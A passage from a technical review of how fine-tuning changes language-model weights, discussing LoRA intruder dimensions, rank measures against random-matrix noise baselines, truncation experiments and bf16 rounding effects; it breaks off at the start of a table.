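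The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning also depends on looking only at the strongest vectors. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, trained a small Qwen model on a mixture of maths, translation and instructions in Hausa. They adapted one MLP matrix in each layer, either with LoRA or by training all its weights. They compared every input direction in three of these matrices with the pretrained ones, at a strict threshold of 0.9. Directions without a match accounted for 94% of the sum of the singular values when they trained all the weights, and 96% with LoRA.

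At that threshold, two old directions that blend evenly both count as unmatched, so ordinary mixing among directions of similar strength could explain much of this. The raw counts are even less informative. Training only the singular values can't change the direction of any singular vector, yet 3,822 of the 4,864 directions still had no match. Nearly 4,000 of the 4,864 have zero strength in these matrices, and the software that computes the SVD can return any set of perpendicular vectors to represent them. Sawada and Goyal note that the counts depend on this choice and treat them as descriptive.

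### Intruders, accuracy and forgetting

If intruders held the new skill, we might expect models with more of them to do better on the new task. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 RoBERTa adapters on MNLI at several learning rates. After each pass through the data, they measured accuracy and forgetting, with forgetting defined as the loss on a sample of RoBERTa's pretraining text.

The number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.971 with forgetting. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.34, which was not statistically significant. In LLaMA2-7B, the correlations were 0.59 with forgetting and −0.32 with accuracy, and again only the correlation with forgetting was significant.

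Neither result shows much by itself. The reported p-values correspond to about 15 measurements for RoBERTa and 30 for LLaMA2-7B, and the RoBERTa runs ended with similar accuracies, so there was little variation in accuracy for intruders to explain. The correlation of 0.971 may be weaker evidence than it looks, because longer training and higher learning rates could increase both intruders and forgetting without one causing the other.

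Intruder counts are also a poor way to compare forgetting in LoRA and full fine-tuning. In the main experiments, fully fine-tuned models forgot more than LoRA models despite having almost no intruders, even on RoBERTa tasks where the two methods reached about the same accuracy. Full fine-tuning evidently causes forgetting in some other way. At high learning rates, however, LoRA models had many intruders and forgot more than fully fine-tuned models.

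### Shrinking an intruder

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed their strength after training. In each matrix that contained an intruder, they took the strongest one, with singular value $\sigma_i$ and vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$, and set

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

At λ = 1 nothing changes, at λ = 0.3 the intruder keeps 30% of its strength, and at λ = 0 it disappears. The table shows some of the results, all as relative changes, so a 10% loss from an accuracy of 60% would leave 54%. "Forgetting removed" is the share of the forgetting caused by fine-tuning that rescaling the intruder undid.

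| Model and task | LoRA rank | Accuracy change, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting removed, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy change, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting removed, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, maths | 16 | −2.7% | 28.2% | −15.0% | 46.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, maths | 64 | +0.3% | 14.2% | −5.8% | 29.1% |
| LLaMA2-7B, maths | 256 | +0.5% | 15.5% | −0.1% | 33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 16 | −0.1% | 13.2% | −1.6% | 37.5% |
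| LLaMA2-7B, code | 256 | −0.9% | 7.0% | −4.3% | 12.8% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | −0.6% | 11.0% | −8.3% | 14.5% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 8 | −0.2% | 14.5% | −1.9% | 23.1% |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 8 | 0.0% | 33.2% | −1.6% | 50.6% |

The rank-256 maths model is the most striking case. Scaling its top intruder dimensions down to 30% of their strength reduced forgetting by a third with almost no loss of accuracy. Scaling them to 50% reduced forgetting by a quarter and raised accuracy by 1.8%.

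Other models lost more accuracy. The rank-16 maths model lost 15% of its accuracy at λ = 0.3, and the rank-1 MNLI model lost 18.7% at λ = 0.1, which would take it from about 87% to about 71%. These intruders must have carried something the task needed. For maths and MNLI, the loss was larger at lower ranks, perhaps because a small adapter has few other directions. The code results don't follow that pattern, although a change of one or two percent on HumanEval is only about one problem.

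As a control in the RoBERTa models, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank a neighbouring singular vector that was about as strong as the intruder but matched a pretrained one. Forgetting increased sharply, and accuracy fell more than when they shrank the intruder. Strengthening intruders also increased forgetting. These results are good evidence that intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting.

They are less informative about where the new skill is. A pretrained vector probably supports general language ability, which the new task also requires, so we would expect shrinking it to do more damage than shrinking an intruder, even if the intruder held a new mechanism. A shrunken intruder is also still present, and a classifier's answer depends only on which label scores highest, so a new mechanism could work at 30% strength and still give nearly all the same answers. Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude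 only that the task doesn't depend on the size of the intruder's singular value. They also changed just one intruder per matrix, and adapters with a rank above 1 can produce several.

The formula has another limitation. For any singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix,

$$\sigma_i v_i^{\top} = u_i^{\top}(W + \Delta W) = u_i^{\top}W + u_i^{\top}\Delta W.$$

The term they shrink therefore contains everything the matrix outputs along $u_i$, including what the pretrained matrix already output there. This may be why setting λ to 0.1 reduced forgetting slightly less than setting it to 0.3 in four of the six RoBERTa models. Subtracting $u_i u_i^{\top}\Delta W$ instead would undo only what fine-tuning added along that direction. If the new ability then disappeared, it would be worth tracing the components that depended on that direction and checking whether they had the same function before fine-tuning.

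### Six tasks in a row

Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence: MNLI, QQP, SST-2 (sentiment), SIQA and WinoGrande (both common sense), and FEVER (fact-checking). After each task, they merged the adapter into the model's weights and started a fresh one. Before testing the model on any task, they retrained that task's output layer, so a fall in accuracy reflected damage to the rest of the network.

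LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. As training went on, LoRA models of every rank lost earlier abilities faster than the fully fine-tuned model. The lowest ranks, which had the most intruders, did worst. Each task added its own intruders to the LoRA models, while full fine-tuning left the leading pretrained directions largely in place.

Each task used a new adapter with new random starting values in A, which could produce a different set of strong directions whatever the adapter learned. So each set of intruders may not be specific to its task. The experiment also doesn't establish that the accumulation of intruders caused the decline, because it didn't shrink them between tasks.

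### Why effective rank is not enough

Effective rank might seem a simpler measure of the same thing, since intruders are most common under a tight rank cap. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured it for RoBERTa updates trained on MNLI. Full fine-tuning updates consistently had an effective rank above 400, out of a maximum of 768. Even a full-rank LoRA adapter (r = 768) had a far lower effective rank, which stayed above 100 with α = 2r and below 50 with α fixed at 8.

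The scaling factor α/r is 2 in the first case and about 0.01 in the second. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) shows that, as r grows very large, an adapter's outputs and gradients stay at a stable size only if the scaling factor shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{r}$. With a fixed α, the factor shrinks in proportion to 1/r, which is too fast and holds back high-rank adapters. By the same analysis, setting α = 2r keeps the factor constant, which makes it too large at high ranks, although a lower learning rate can compensate.

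With α = 8, adapters of every rank had intruders, and the high-rank ones forgot more than they did with α = 2r. So among LoRA models, low effective rank seems to go with intruders and forgetting. But full fine-tuning had the highest effective rank and still forgot more than LoRA did with α = 2r. Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that effective rank can't explain the differences in behaviour. Effective rank is also a single number for a whole update, so we can't use it to choose a direction to shrink.

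Sawada and Goyal found that LoRA often leaves much of its rank unused. In their mixed-domain training, adapters with ranks of 256, 512 and 896 had effective ranks of only 145, 265 and 361. They added a term to the training objective that rewards an even spectrum. With one setting of this term, the effective rank of the largest adapter rose to 888, and the model fitted its training data better and forgot less. Yet unmatched directions still held 97% of the sum of the singular values, almost the same share as before. A model can evidently forget much less without bringing its directions closer to the pretrained ones, at least by this strict measure. The cause of the improvement is uncertain, because limiting the update's largest singular value achieved much of the same benefit.

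### Whether intruders hold new machinery

Intruders seem to develop as the model learns. Shuttleworth and colleagues followed individual intruders through training and found that their singular values grew while their directions kept changing. Rank-8 adapters produced more intruders when trained on more data. Rank-1 adapters produced about the same number however much data they were trained on, perhaps because they can express so little.

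Shuttleworth and colleagues conjecture that intruders are specific to the new task, since LoRA learns them only from the fine-tuning data. As evidence, they note that strengthening an intruder by half barely changed accuracy on the task but greatly increased forgetting. This is good evidence that intruders interfere with the model's general abilities, but weak evidence that they do anything special for the task. A random direction might interfere in much the same way, and Shuttleworth and colleagues point out that adding a strong enough random direction to a matrix also creates an intruder.

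A more serious problem for the construction reading is that it treats high rank and prominent new singular vectors as signs of the same thing, but in these experiments they occur under different methods. Full fine-tuning produces updates of high effective rank with almost no intruder dimensions, while LoRA produces updates of low effective rank with many. At least one of these signs must be misleading, unless the two methods build new mechanisms in quite different ways.

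Models also don't seem to need intruders to learn these tasks. On MNLI, full fine-tuning reached 87.5% accuracy and the rank-8 adapter reached 87.0%. When Xie and Alanwar retrained their Mistral LoRA adapter on maths at half the learning rate, the share of matrices with intruders fell from 91% to 27%, while accuracy on 500 GSM8K problems rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. But the absence of intruders doesn't prove reuse, because full fine-tuning could spread a new mechanism over hundreds of weaker directions that a search of the top 10 would miss.

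The construction reading also fits poorly with evidence about which features each method favours. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* reports that LoRA consistently prefers features that were already common in the pretraining data, while full fine-tuning prefers simple ones. If this also holds for the models with intruder dimensions, then LoRA produces more "new" directions than full fine-tuning while relying more on familiar features.

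Code is the most promising exception. When Shuttleworth and colleagues looked beyond the top 10 vectors, LoRA usually had more intruders than full fine-tuning, however much of the matrix they included. But in LLaMA2-7B models trained on code instructions, the two methods had very similar numbers of intruders across the whole matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues think this is probably because code is so different from ordinary language. That would fit the construction reading, since a domain that different might require new directions under either method.

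A simpler explanation is that full fine-tuning on code may have made larger updates, and a large update can scramble the closely spaced vectors lower in the ranking whatever the model learns. Turkoglu and colleagues' control would help to distinguish these explanations. If random noise of the same size as the code update produced just as many intruders, their number would be no evidence that learning to code had required new directions.

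## Whether high rank is signal or noise

Altaf's instruction-tuned Qwen update has 97% of full rank by the crudest measure, which counts singular values at least one hundredth as large as the top one. The difference between two random initialisations of the same model, which is pure noise, has 99.6% by the same measure. So a rank of 97% isn't by itself evidence that fine-tuning built a lot of new structure.

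The fine-tuning update has a few strong directions, which clearly come from training and not from noise, and a long tail of weak ones. Most of the directions are in the tail, so a high rank mainly reflects the weak directions, and it is much harder to establish what they do.

### Comparing an update with noise

The table gives five rank measures, as percentages of the maximum rank, for the instruction update and for the difference between random initialisations. The last column shows how far the update falls below this noise baseline.

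| Measure | Instruction update | Noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 97.3% | 99.6% | 2% |
| Effective rank | 81.6% | 92.8% | 12% |
| 90% energy rank | 54.1% | 71.6% | 24% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 75.4% | 49% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% | 78% |

Noise has 4.5 times the stable rank of the update. The gap widens down the table because the later measures give more weight to the strongest directions, and the update's top direction holds 4.2% of its energy, compared with 0.6% for noise. The threshold in the first measure is arbitrary, and raising it from 1% to 10% widens the gap from 2% to 18%.

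For models that other people have released, Altaf uses a matrix of random Gaussian numbers with the same shape as each weight matrix. A result from random-matrix theory, the Marchenko–Pastur law, describes how the singular values of such a matrix spread out and where they stop. It gives noise a stable rank of about

$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)^2}.$$

The stable rank of a noise matrix is a quarter of the maximum if the matrix is square, and 49% of the maximum for the 4864 × 896 matrices in this Qwen model. A stable rank of 25% is therefore no more concentrated than noise in a square matrix, but it is in these Qwen matrices, so the baseline has to match the matrix's shape.

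Having a lower stable rank than noise is a weak test of an update. The pretrained weights also have a stable rank well below that of noise, at 17.8%. Altaf also found that one released OLMo 2 model had not been trained from its apparent base model. The two didn't share a random initialisation, yet the difference between them had a stable rank of 7.7%, almost the same as the 8.0% for the model's real update. No rank measure would have exposed the mistake, but the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights did, because it was zero.

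### What different kinds of training leave behind

If concentration reflected what the model had learned, different kinds of training should produce different spectra. Altaf trained the same Qwen model on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code, using about the same number of tokens of each. The stable ranks were 9.7%, 9.3% and 9.4%. In a second small model, SmolLM2-360M, the stable ranks varied more with the data, but the value for instructions fell between the other two.

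The next comparison used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. In a control run, Altaf swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs, leaving no overall preference to learn. The properly trained model favoured the better answer in 65% of held-out pairs and the control did so in 51%, about chance. The stable ranks of their updates were 5.3% and 5.5%, so learning the preferences made almost no difference to the shape of the spectrum.

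Training on Wikipedia articles with the words in random order produced the most concentrated update. Its stable rank was 4.2% in Qwen and 0.9% in SmolLM2, where one direction held 21% of the energy. A model can learn little from such text beyond which words are common. Altaf could not explain the result, but it means strong directions aren't a reliable sign of useful learning either.

The directions are more informative. Two DPO runs with different random seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.084, while the second run and the control had a similarity of 0.001. In both comparisons, the two runs shared 16% of their training pairs. This evidence comes from only one control run on one model, but it suggests that what the model learned affects the update's direction far more than how its energy is spread.

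### Why the spectrum of the whole matrix hides the update

In 2024, Biderman and colleagues found that adding weak Gaussian noise to a pretrained matrix W gives a spectrum much like that of the whole fine-tuned matrix W + ΔW, and concluded that there was nothing extraordinary about the fine-tuned spectrum. Their conclusion is correct, but we can't learn much about the update ΔW from this comparison, because no singular value of W + ΔW can differ from the corresponding one of W by more than the largest singular value of ΔW. A small update therefore barely changes the large singular values, whether it is random or learned.

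The rank they measured for ΔW is high but clearly below that of noise. Their query update has a 90% energy rank of just over 1,500. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a random matrix of the same size would have one of about 2,090.

Altaf gives an example of how little the whole-matrix spectrum can show. In 2025, Wu and colleagues observed that post-training hardly changes the effective rank of W, and took this as a sign that post-training is superficial. In Qwen3-0.6B, the real update changed that rank by 0.13%. A Gaussian update of the same size changed it by only 0.5%, but cut the base model's accuracy on GSM8K maths problems from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. An update with exactly the real singular values but random directions cut accuracy to 5.8%. The real update produced a working assistant that scored 64.5% in its own chat format.

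The test covers one model and one task, and some of the damaged models' answers were cut off before they finished. Even among the answers that finished, only 7–8% were correct. So two updates with identical spectra can have opposite effects on a model.

### How training adds rank without function

Ordinary training can produce a long tail even when the task needs only one direction. Each step uses a small batch of examples, so the gradient depends partly on which examples were drawn. Suppose every step adds 1 unit along a fixed direction that the task needs and 30 units along a random one. After 1,000 steps in a large matrix, the fixed direction has a strength of about 1,000. The random directions barely overlap, so they remain about 1,000 separate directions with strengths of around 30. The update has a rank of about 1,001, although the task needed only 1. In practice, some of the extra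 directions may store details of particular examples, so they aren't necessarily useless.

The optimiser adds rank too. Adam, the usual choice, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, and on its first step it keeps little more than each entry's sign. For example, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is i − j + ½ has rank 2 however large it is. The matrix of its signs, which has +1 on and below the diagonal and −1 above it, has full rank.

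Most released models store their weights in bf16, a format with only 8 significant bits, so a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. Rounding thousands of rows of weights to this format adds a small, nearly random matrix to the update, which gives it full rank. Rounding can also erase changes that are too small to store. In Altaf's first attempt at these experiments, which kept the weights in bf16 during training, between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed.

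To find out how much of an update could be rounding error, Altaf simulated that error and counted how many of the update's singular values were larger than any the error could produce. In most of the released models, more than 90% of the singular values were larger. In the preference-training and reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo 2 1B, only 13% and 3% were, although both updates were above 90% of full rank by the simple count.

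Rounding also complicates a well-known result about reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of each model's weights hadn't changed, but in the four models whose ranks the paper lists, the updates averaged more than 99% of full rank. The paper concludes that training changes a small set of weights, but that these changes span almost the whole space.

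A sparse matrix can easily have full rank. Only 0.02% of the entries in a 4096 × 4096 identity matrix are non-zero, yet its rank is 4096. Changes scattered over 5% of a matrix will almost always have full rank, whatever their effect on the model, so the high rank adds little once we know the update is sparse.

The sparsity is partly an effect of storing weights in bf16. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* points out that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers depends on their size. Using a tolerance that scales with the weight, it found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged in a newer set of models. Most of the sparsity disappeared when the learning rate was raised enough for small changes to survive rounding. The paper argues that reinforcement learning favours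 certain weights, and that rounding exaggerates this by hiding smaller changes to the others.

Some evidence suggests that the favoured weights matter for performance. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The restricted model scored 72.2% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 69.8% for the model from the first run. Changing the weights that rounding had left unchanged was evidently unnecessary.

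High rank can have sources other than noise. The random-subspace experiments showed that a high-rank update can be useful with very few trainable numbers. *HYPERADAPT* (Gurung and Campbell, 2025) trains only one scaling factor for each row and column of a pretrained matrix, so an m × n matrix has m + n trainable numbers. Scaling a full-rank matrix this way usually produces a high-rank update. On a set of arithmetic tests, Llama-3-8B averaged 75.5% with this method and 66.0% with a rank-1 LoRA adapter of about the same size.

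### Removing the tail

Removing the tail is a more direct way to test whether it matters. Researchers decompose ΔW, keep its top k directions, add the truncated update to the pretrained matrix and test the model. The smallest k that preserves performance is the update's functional rank. This rank depends on the test, since directions that don't matter for maths may matter for something else.

Truncating fine-tuning updates to low rank began as a way to save storage. Ryu, Seo and Yoo (2023), in *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*, stored fine-tuned models this way and reported that it preserved performance on a range of tasks. Later compression work was less favourable to plain truncation. Altaf notes that truncation hurt performance in the work on Delta-CoMe, while another method, BitDelta, kept only the sign of every entry and one scale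 per matrix with little loss.

Truncation works best on updates from training in which the model learns from its own attempts. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps only the top direction of each matrix's update and rescales it to the size of the full update. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) uses the same procedure and cites earlier work in which such a rank-1 model had roughly the same reasoning performance as the fully trained one. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a model that controls robots, four directions per matrix kept nearly all of the gain from the tested modules. It does not mention rescaling.

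*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own solutions and a teacher model guides it towards better ones. Keeping only the top 1% of the distillation update's directions, rescaled to the original size, recovered 120% of the gain on AIME 2024 and 115% on AIME 2025. The same operation substantially damaged a model trained by supervised fine-tuning.

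This could mean that supervised updates need more directions, which would fit the evidence that supervised training makes a model absorb more detail. But rescaling makes the comparison harder to interpret. If the only direction kept holds 4.2% of an update's energy, rescaling it to the update's full size makes it nearly five times as strong. The less energy the kept directions hold, the more rescaling magnifies them, and this magnification alone could harm the model.

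Recovery can be measured against the model's final performance or against its gain from training. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) found that keeping 10% of the rank recovered over 95% of the full model's reasoning performance after either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation. This is a weaker result than recovering 95% of the gain. If training raised accuracy from 60% to 70%, a truncated model scoring 66.5% would have 95% of the final performance but only 65% of the gain.

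Truncation also makes an update smaller, which can help regardless of which directions it removes. Altaf tested this on Qwen3-0.6B. Removing the weakest 17% of directions, which held 1.1% of the update's energy, had no measurable effect on GSM8K accuracy. Removing 59% of the energy lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on a sample of 300 problems, though unfinished answers may explain some of the drop. On the full test, shrinking the whole update to about three-quarters of its strength raised accuracy by 3.4 points, more than any of the edits that shrank only the tail. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar effect in corrupted adapters. Compressing them to rank 1 restored much of the model's accuracy, but rescaling the rank-1 update explained a substantial part of the recovery.

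The same paper trained adapters at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 16 and compressed them all to the same rank-1 form. Recovery was much stronger when the adapter had extra rank during training. A low functional rank therefore doesn't prove that the model could have learned as well under a low rank cap, because directions that are dispensable after training may have helped the model learn.

### Whether the tail is really noise

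Some tails clearly affect behaviour. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) studied models that had learned to rely on misleading patterns in their training data. Truncating their updates reduced this reliance but preserved accuracy on the task, so the tail would have looked like noise if only accuracy had been measured. The spectra weren't low-rank, so the paper infers that task-relevant inputs mostly activate the top directions and shortcut-related inputs mostly activate the bottom ones.

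The robot experiments support the same conclusion. When *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* removed the top four directions and kept the rest (the tail), one model did worse on five of six benchmarks than it had before training. If the tail had no effect, the model would have performed as it did before training. The tail may contain adjustments that only work alongside the top four directions, or it may be harmful noise that those directions outweigh.

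A small singular value doesn't guarantee a small effect either, because the effect also depends on how often inputs activate the direction and how later layers use the output. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) demonstrated this on a pretrained matrix rather than an update. It truncated the matrix that turns a model's final state into word predictions. At 20% of the rank, keeping the directions with the largest singular values raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than keeping randomly chosen ones.

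A truncation test therefore needs controls. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), a study of small networks, includes good ones. In one transformer matrix, keeping the top 13 of 128 directions gave 99.8% accuracy, while keeping the bottom 13 gave 5.5%, a random 13 gave 3.5%, and a random subspace of the same dimension gave 12.5%. The top directions carried the computation in that matrix. Another network needed about 89 of 128 directions, and the contrast there was weaker because any two selections that large overlap heavily.

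### Edits of known size

Nobody knows how much a model had to learn from ordinary fine-tuning data. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) avoided this problem by training a 31-million-parameter model entirely on invented facts. The model learned six attributes for each of 120,000 subjects, with 400 possible values per attribute. They then used full fine-tuning to change one fact, change ten facts, or make the model give the same value of one attribute for every subject. They measured rank by counting the directions needed to capture 95% of each update.

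Changing one fact produced a rank below 40 out of a possible 256, especially in the MLP layers. Larger edits produced much higher ranks, even when ten facts all changed from the same old value to the same new one. But the ten-edit dataset was ten single-edit datasets joined together, so the model also trained on ten times as many examples. The longer training could have raised the rank by itself, so it's unclear whether larger edits need more directions. In Altaf's experiments, training on code for about 2.7 times as many steps raised the stable rank of the Qwen update from 9.4% to 11.4%.

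Rank also depended on how much of the network could change. When Iofinova and Alistarh trained only some of the model's six blocks, the rank of the larger edits fell, in some cases by a factor of 10. The changes to individual facts could still succeed, so much of their rank under full fine-tuning was unnecessary. The rank of the single edit instead rose by up to 27% when only one block could change.

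The rank of the full fine-tuning update was a poor predictor of the LoRA rank the model needed. Full fine-tuning produced updates of very different rank for one edit and for ten identical edits, but a rank-32 adapter could handle either case. Ten different edits required a rank of at least 64. At rank 32, several blocks generally had to be adapted for the edit to succeed, while at rank 64 or above, adapting one block could be enough. Iofinova and Alistarh conclude that updates of very different dimensions can make the same edit.

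### A medical update that resembles noise

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) examines two released medical models, MedGemma-4B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, by subtracting the weights of the general models they came from. The MedGemma update is spread across many directions. In its MLP matrices, the effective rank averages about 2,170 out of 2,560, and the top 32 directions hold only 3.3% to 3.9% of the energy.

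The paper gives no noise baseline, but the Marchenko–Pastur law gives one. In a random matrix of the same shape as these (10,240 × 2,560), the top 32 directions would hold at most about 2.8% of the energy. By this measure, the MLP update is only slightly more concentrated than noise.

Despite its diffuse spectrum, MedGemma's update improves accuracy on medical questions. Gemma answered 49.8% of 1,810 questions correctly, and MedGemma answered 58.2%. Adding the update for all the attention and MLP matrices to Gemma reproduced 97% of that gain, and adding the MLP part alone reproduced 70%. A diffuse spectrum therefore doesn't show that an update is useless. The gain may come from many weak directions or from a few useful ones hidden among noise. The audit didn't truncate the updates, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

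It did test whether the MLP matrices were special. Random selections of matrices with the same total number of parameters reproduced 81% of the gain on average, more than the MLP matrices did. Random selections also did slightly better in HuatuoGPT. The effect of a part of the update seems to depend in large part on how much of the update it includes.

### Reporting an update's rank

A useful report of an update's rank would follow these steps:

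1. Confirm that the fine-tuned model descends from the pretrained one, using the cosine similarity between their weights. Altaf found values of at least 0.99 for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 0.20 to 0.60 for heavily trained specialists.
2. State the precision of the stored weights, the share of entries in ΔW that are exactly zero and the share of directions that rounding alone could have produced.
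3. Give the size of the update relative to the pretrained weights, since rank measures ignore it.
4. Name at least two measures, including one that counts directions and one that emphasises the strongest. Report them separately for each type of matrix, with any thresholds.
5. Put each value next to the same measure for a Gaussian matrix of the same shape and for the pretrained weights.
6. Repeat the training with another random seed, and with scrambled text or shuffled labels for the same number of steps.
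7. Truncate the update and report the share of the training gain that survives, both with and without rescaling. Compare the result with random selections of directions and with the whole update shrunk to the same size, and include tests outside the target task.

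## Whether intruders mark novelty or only strength

Intruder dimensions, like rank measures, need a noise baseline. The natural one is a random direction, which can't encode anything the model learned. Shuttleworth and colleagues expect a random direction to create an intruder once it is stronger than the pretrained matrix's largest singular value. Random-matrix theory shows that a weaker direction can be enough, and Xie and Alanwar use that theory to predict how strong an update must be before an intruder appears in a real language model.

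Their predictions use an update's strength but no information about what it does. They are accurate enough to suggest that an intruder mostly marks an update that is strong in a few directions, whether or not those directions do anything useful.

### How strong a random direction must be

Take a large square matrix with n rows, filled with independent Gaussian numbers of variance 1/n. Its singular values run from 0 to 2. Now add a "spike", a single input–output pairing $\theta u v^{\top}$, where u and v are random directions of length one and θ is the spike's strength. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out what happens to the largest singular value as such a matrix grows. For this matrix and θ > 1, their formulas reduce to

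$$\sigma_{\text{top}} = \theta + \frac{1}{\theta}, \qquad (\tilde u^{\top}u)^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{\theta^2},$$

where $\tilde u$ is the new leading output vector. If θ is 1 or less, the largest singular value stays at 2 and the leading vector has almost no overlap with the spike.

| Spike strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the spike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
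| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

A rough calculation shows why a spike of strength 2 stands out. Without the spike, the matrix turns the input v into a random output of length about 1, nearly at right angles to u. The spike adds 2u, so the output's length becomes about √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24. That is above the old maximum of 2, so the matrix must have a new largest singular value. The input with the longest output blends v with directions that the matrix already amplified, which raises the maximum to 2.5.

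The new leading vector is an intruder. Three-quarters of its squared length lies along the spike, which has a cosine near zero with every old vector, and the remaining quarter is spread over thousands of old vectors. Yet the spike holds only about 0.1% of the energy in a 4096 × 4096 matrix of this kind. Its strength only needs to exceed 1, half of what the rule from Shuttleworth and colleagues would require.

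If the same energy is spread evenly over 16 random directions, each has a strength of 2/√16 = 0.5, which is below the threshold, so no outlier appears. But an input along one of these directions still produces an extra output of length 0.5 along the paired output direction, which later layers can use. A search of the leading singular vectors would miss these directions.

The threshold depends on the shape of the spectrum. For a large square matrix, the critical strength is

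$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{\varphi(z)}, \qquad \varphi(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{z}{z^2-\sigma_i^2},$$

with z just above the largest singular value. Rectangular matrices need a correction for their unequal sides. If many singular values crowd near the top, φ is large and the threshold is low. In the extreme case of a random rotation, whose singular values all equal 1, the threshold is zero. Even a spike of strength 0.1 then raises the largest singular value to about 1.05.

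### Thresholds in real language models

Pretrained matrices are not Gaussian, so Xie and Alanwar put each matrix's measured singular values into the formula. They imagine multiplying a finished LoRA update by a number s, where s = 1 is the update as trained. An intruder should appear at

$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(BA)}.$$

Here $\bar\theta$ is the critical strength for that matrix, $\sigma_1(BA)$ is the largest singular value of the adapter's product, and γ is LoRA's scaling factor, normally α/r. The denominator is therefore the strength of the update's top direction. If $\bar\theta$ is 3 and the top direction has a strength of 2, then s* is 1.5, and the update would have to be 50% stronger to create an intruder. If s* is below 1, the fine-tuned matrix should already contain an intruder.

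They tested this on 18 adapters with ranks of 16 or 256, trained on seven pretrained models. For each adapted matrix, they tried 25 values of s spanning a factor of 100 and recorded where the first intruder appeared among the top ten singular vectors. This took 9,840 scans. Averaged over the adapters, the prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of matrices. The share ranged from 70% for one OLMo-2 adapter to 99% for an adapter trained on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model.

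The theory was also fairly good at separating matrices that had an intruder at s = 1 from those that didn't, with an average AUC of 0.89. Given one matrix of each kind from the same adapter, it identified the one with the intruder about 89% of the time.

The 82% is less impressive next to two simple baselines. Predicting the adapter's median measured threshold for every matrix in it gets 83% of the matrices within a factor of two. This baseline uses the measurements it is supposed to predict and can't distinguish matrices within an adapter, but its success shows that their thresholds are similar enough to make the test easy. The older rule, which uses the largest singular value in place of $\bar\theta$, gets 71% of the matrices within a factor of two but orders them slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.72 against 0.66.

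$\bar\theta$ is also somewhat arbitrary. The formula divides by zero at the largest singular value, so Xie and Alanwar evaluate it slightly above that value. Moving the evaluation point from 0.01% to 3% above the maximum typically changed $\bar\theta$ by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in five of the models and 3.4 to 4.3 in the other two, which is more than the test's tolerance of a factor of two.

Much of the error seems to come from matrices with a few isolated, very large singular values. Ignoring those values raised the rank correlation to 0.90 but made the predicted thresholds too low. The geometric mean of the predictions with and without those values was within a factor of two for 98% of matrices. Xie and Alanwar chose this combination using their own adapters, so the 98% may overstate its accuracy, but the figure was 99.7% on six adapters trained by other people.

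### Why intruders arrive early

Real intruders usually appeared at lower strengths than the main version of the theory predicted, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. This happened in 22 of 24 adapters, counting the six from other people. The theory assumes that the update points in random directions, so an effect of learning could show up in this gap.

To find its source, Xie and Alanwar compared measured and predicted thresholds in 3,992 scans. The median ratio was 0.80. It rose to 0.90 when they used the top direction's actual overlaps with the pretrained vectors instead of assuming that direction was random. It reached 0.95 when they also considered the adapter's other directions, any of which might cross the threshold first.

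Part of the gap arises because an adapter has several chances to produce an intruder. The rest suggests that, as expected, trained updates don't point in quite random directions. This departure from randomness may reflect what the model learned, but it shifts the threshold only slightly.

### Five artificial updates

The clearest evidence comes from updates that involved no training. Xie and Alanwar constructed five kinds of update for about 24 matrices from a Qwen model. All five had the same Frobenius norm, twice the matrix's critical strength. If an update put all of that norm into one random direction, the theory predicted an intruder at s = 0.5.

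| How the update spreads its energy | Where it points | Result |
|---|---|---|
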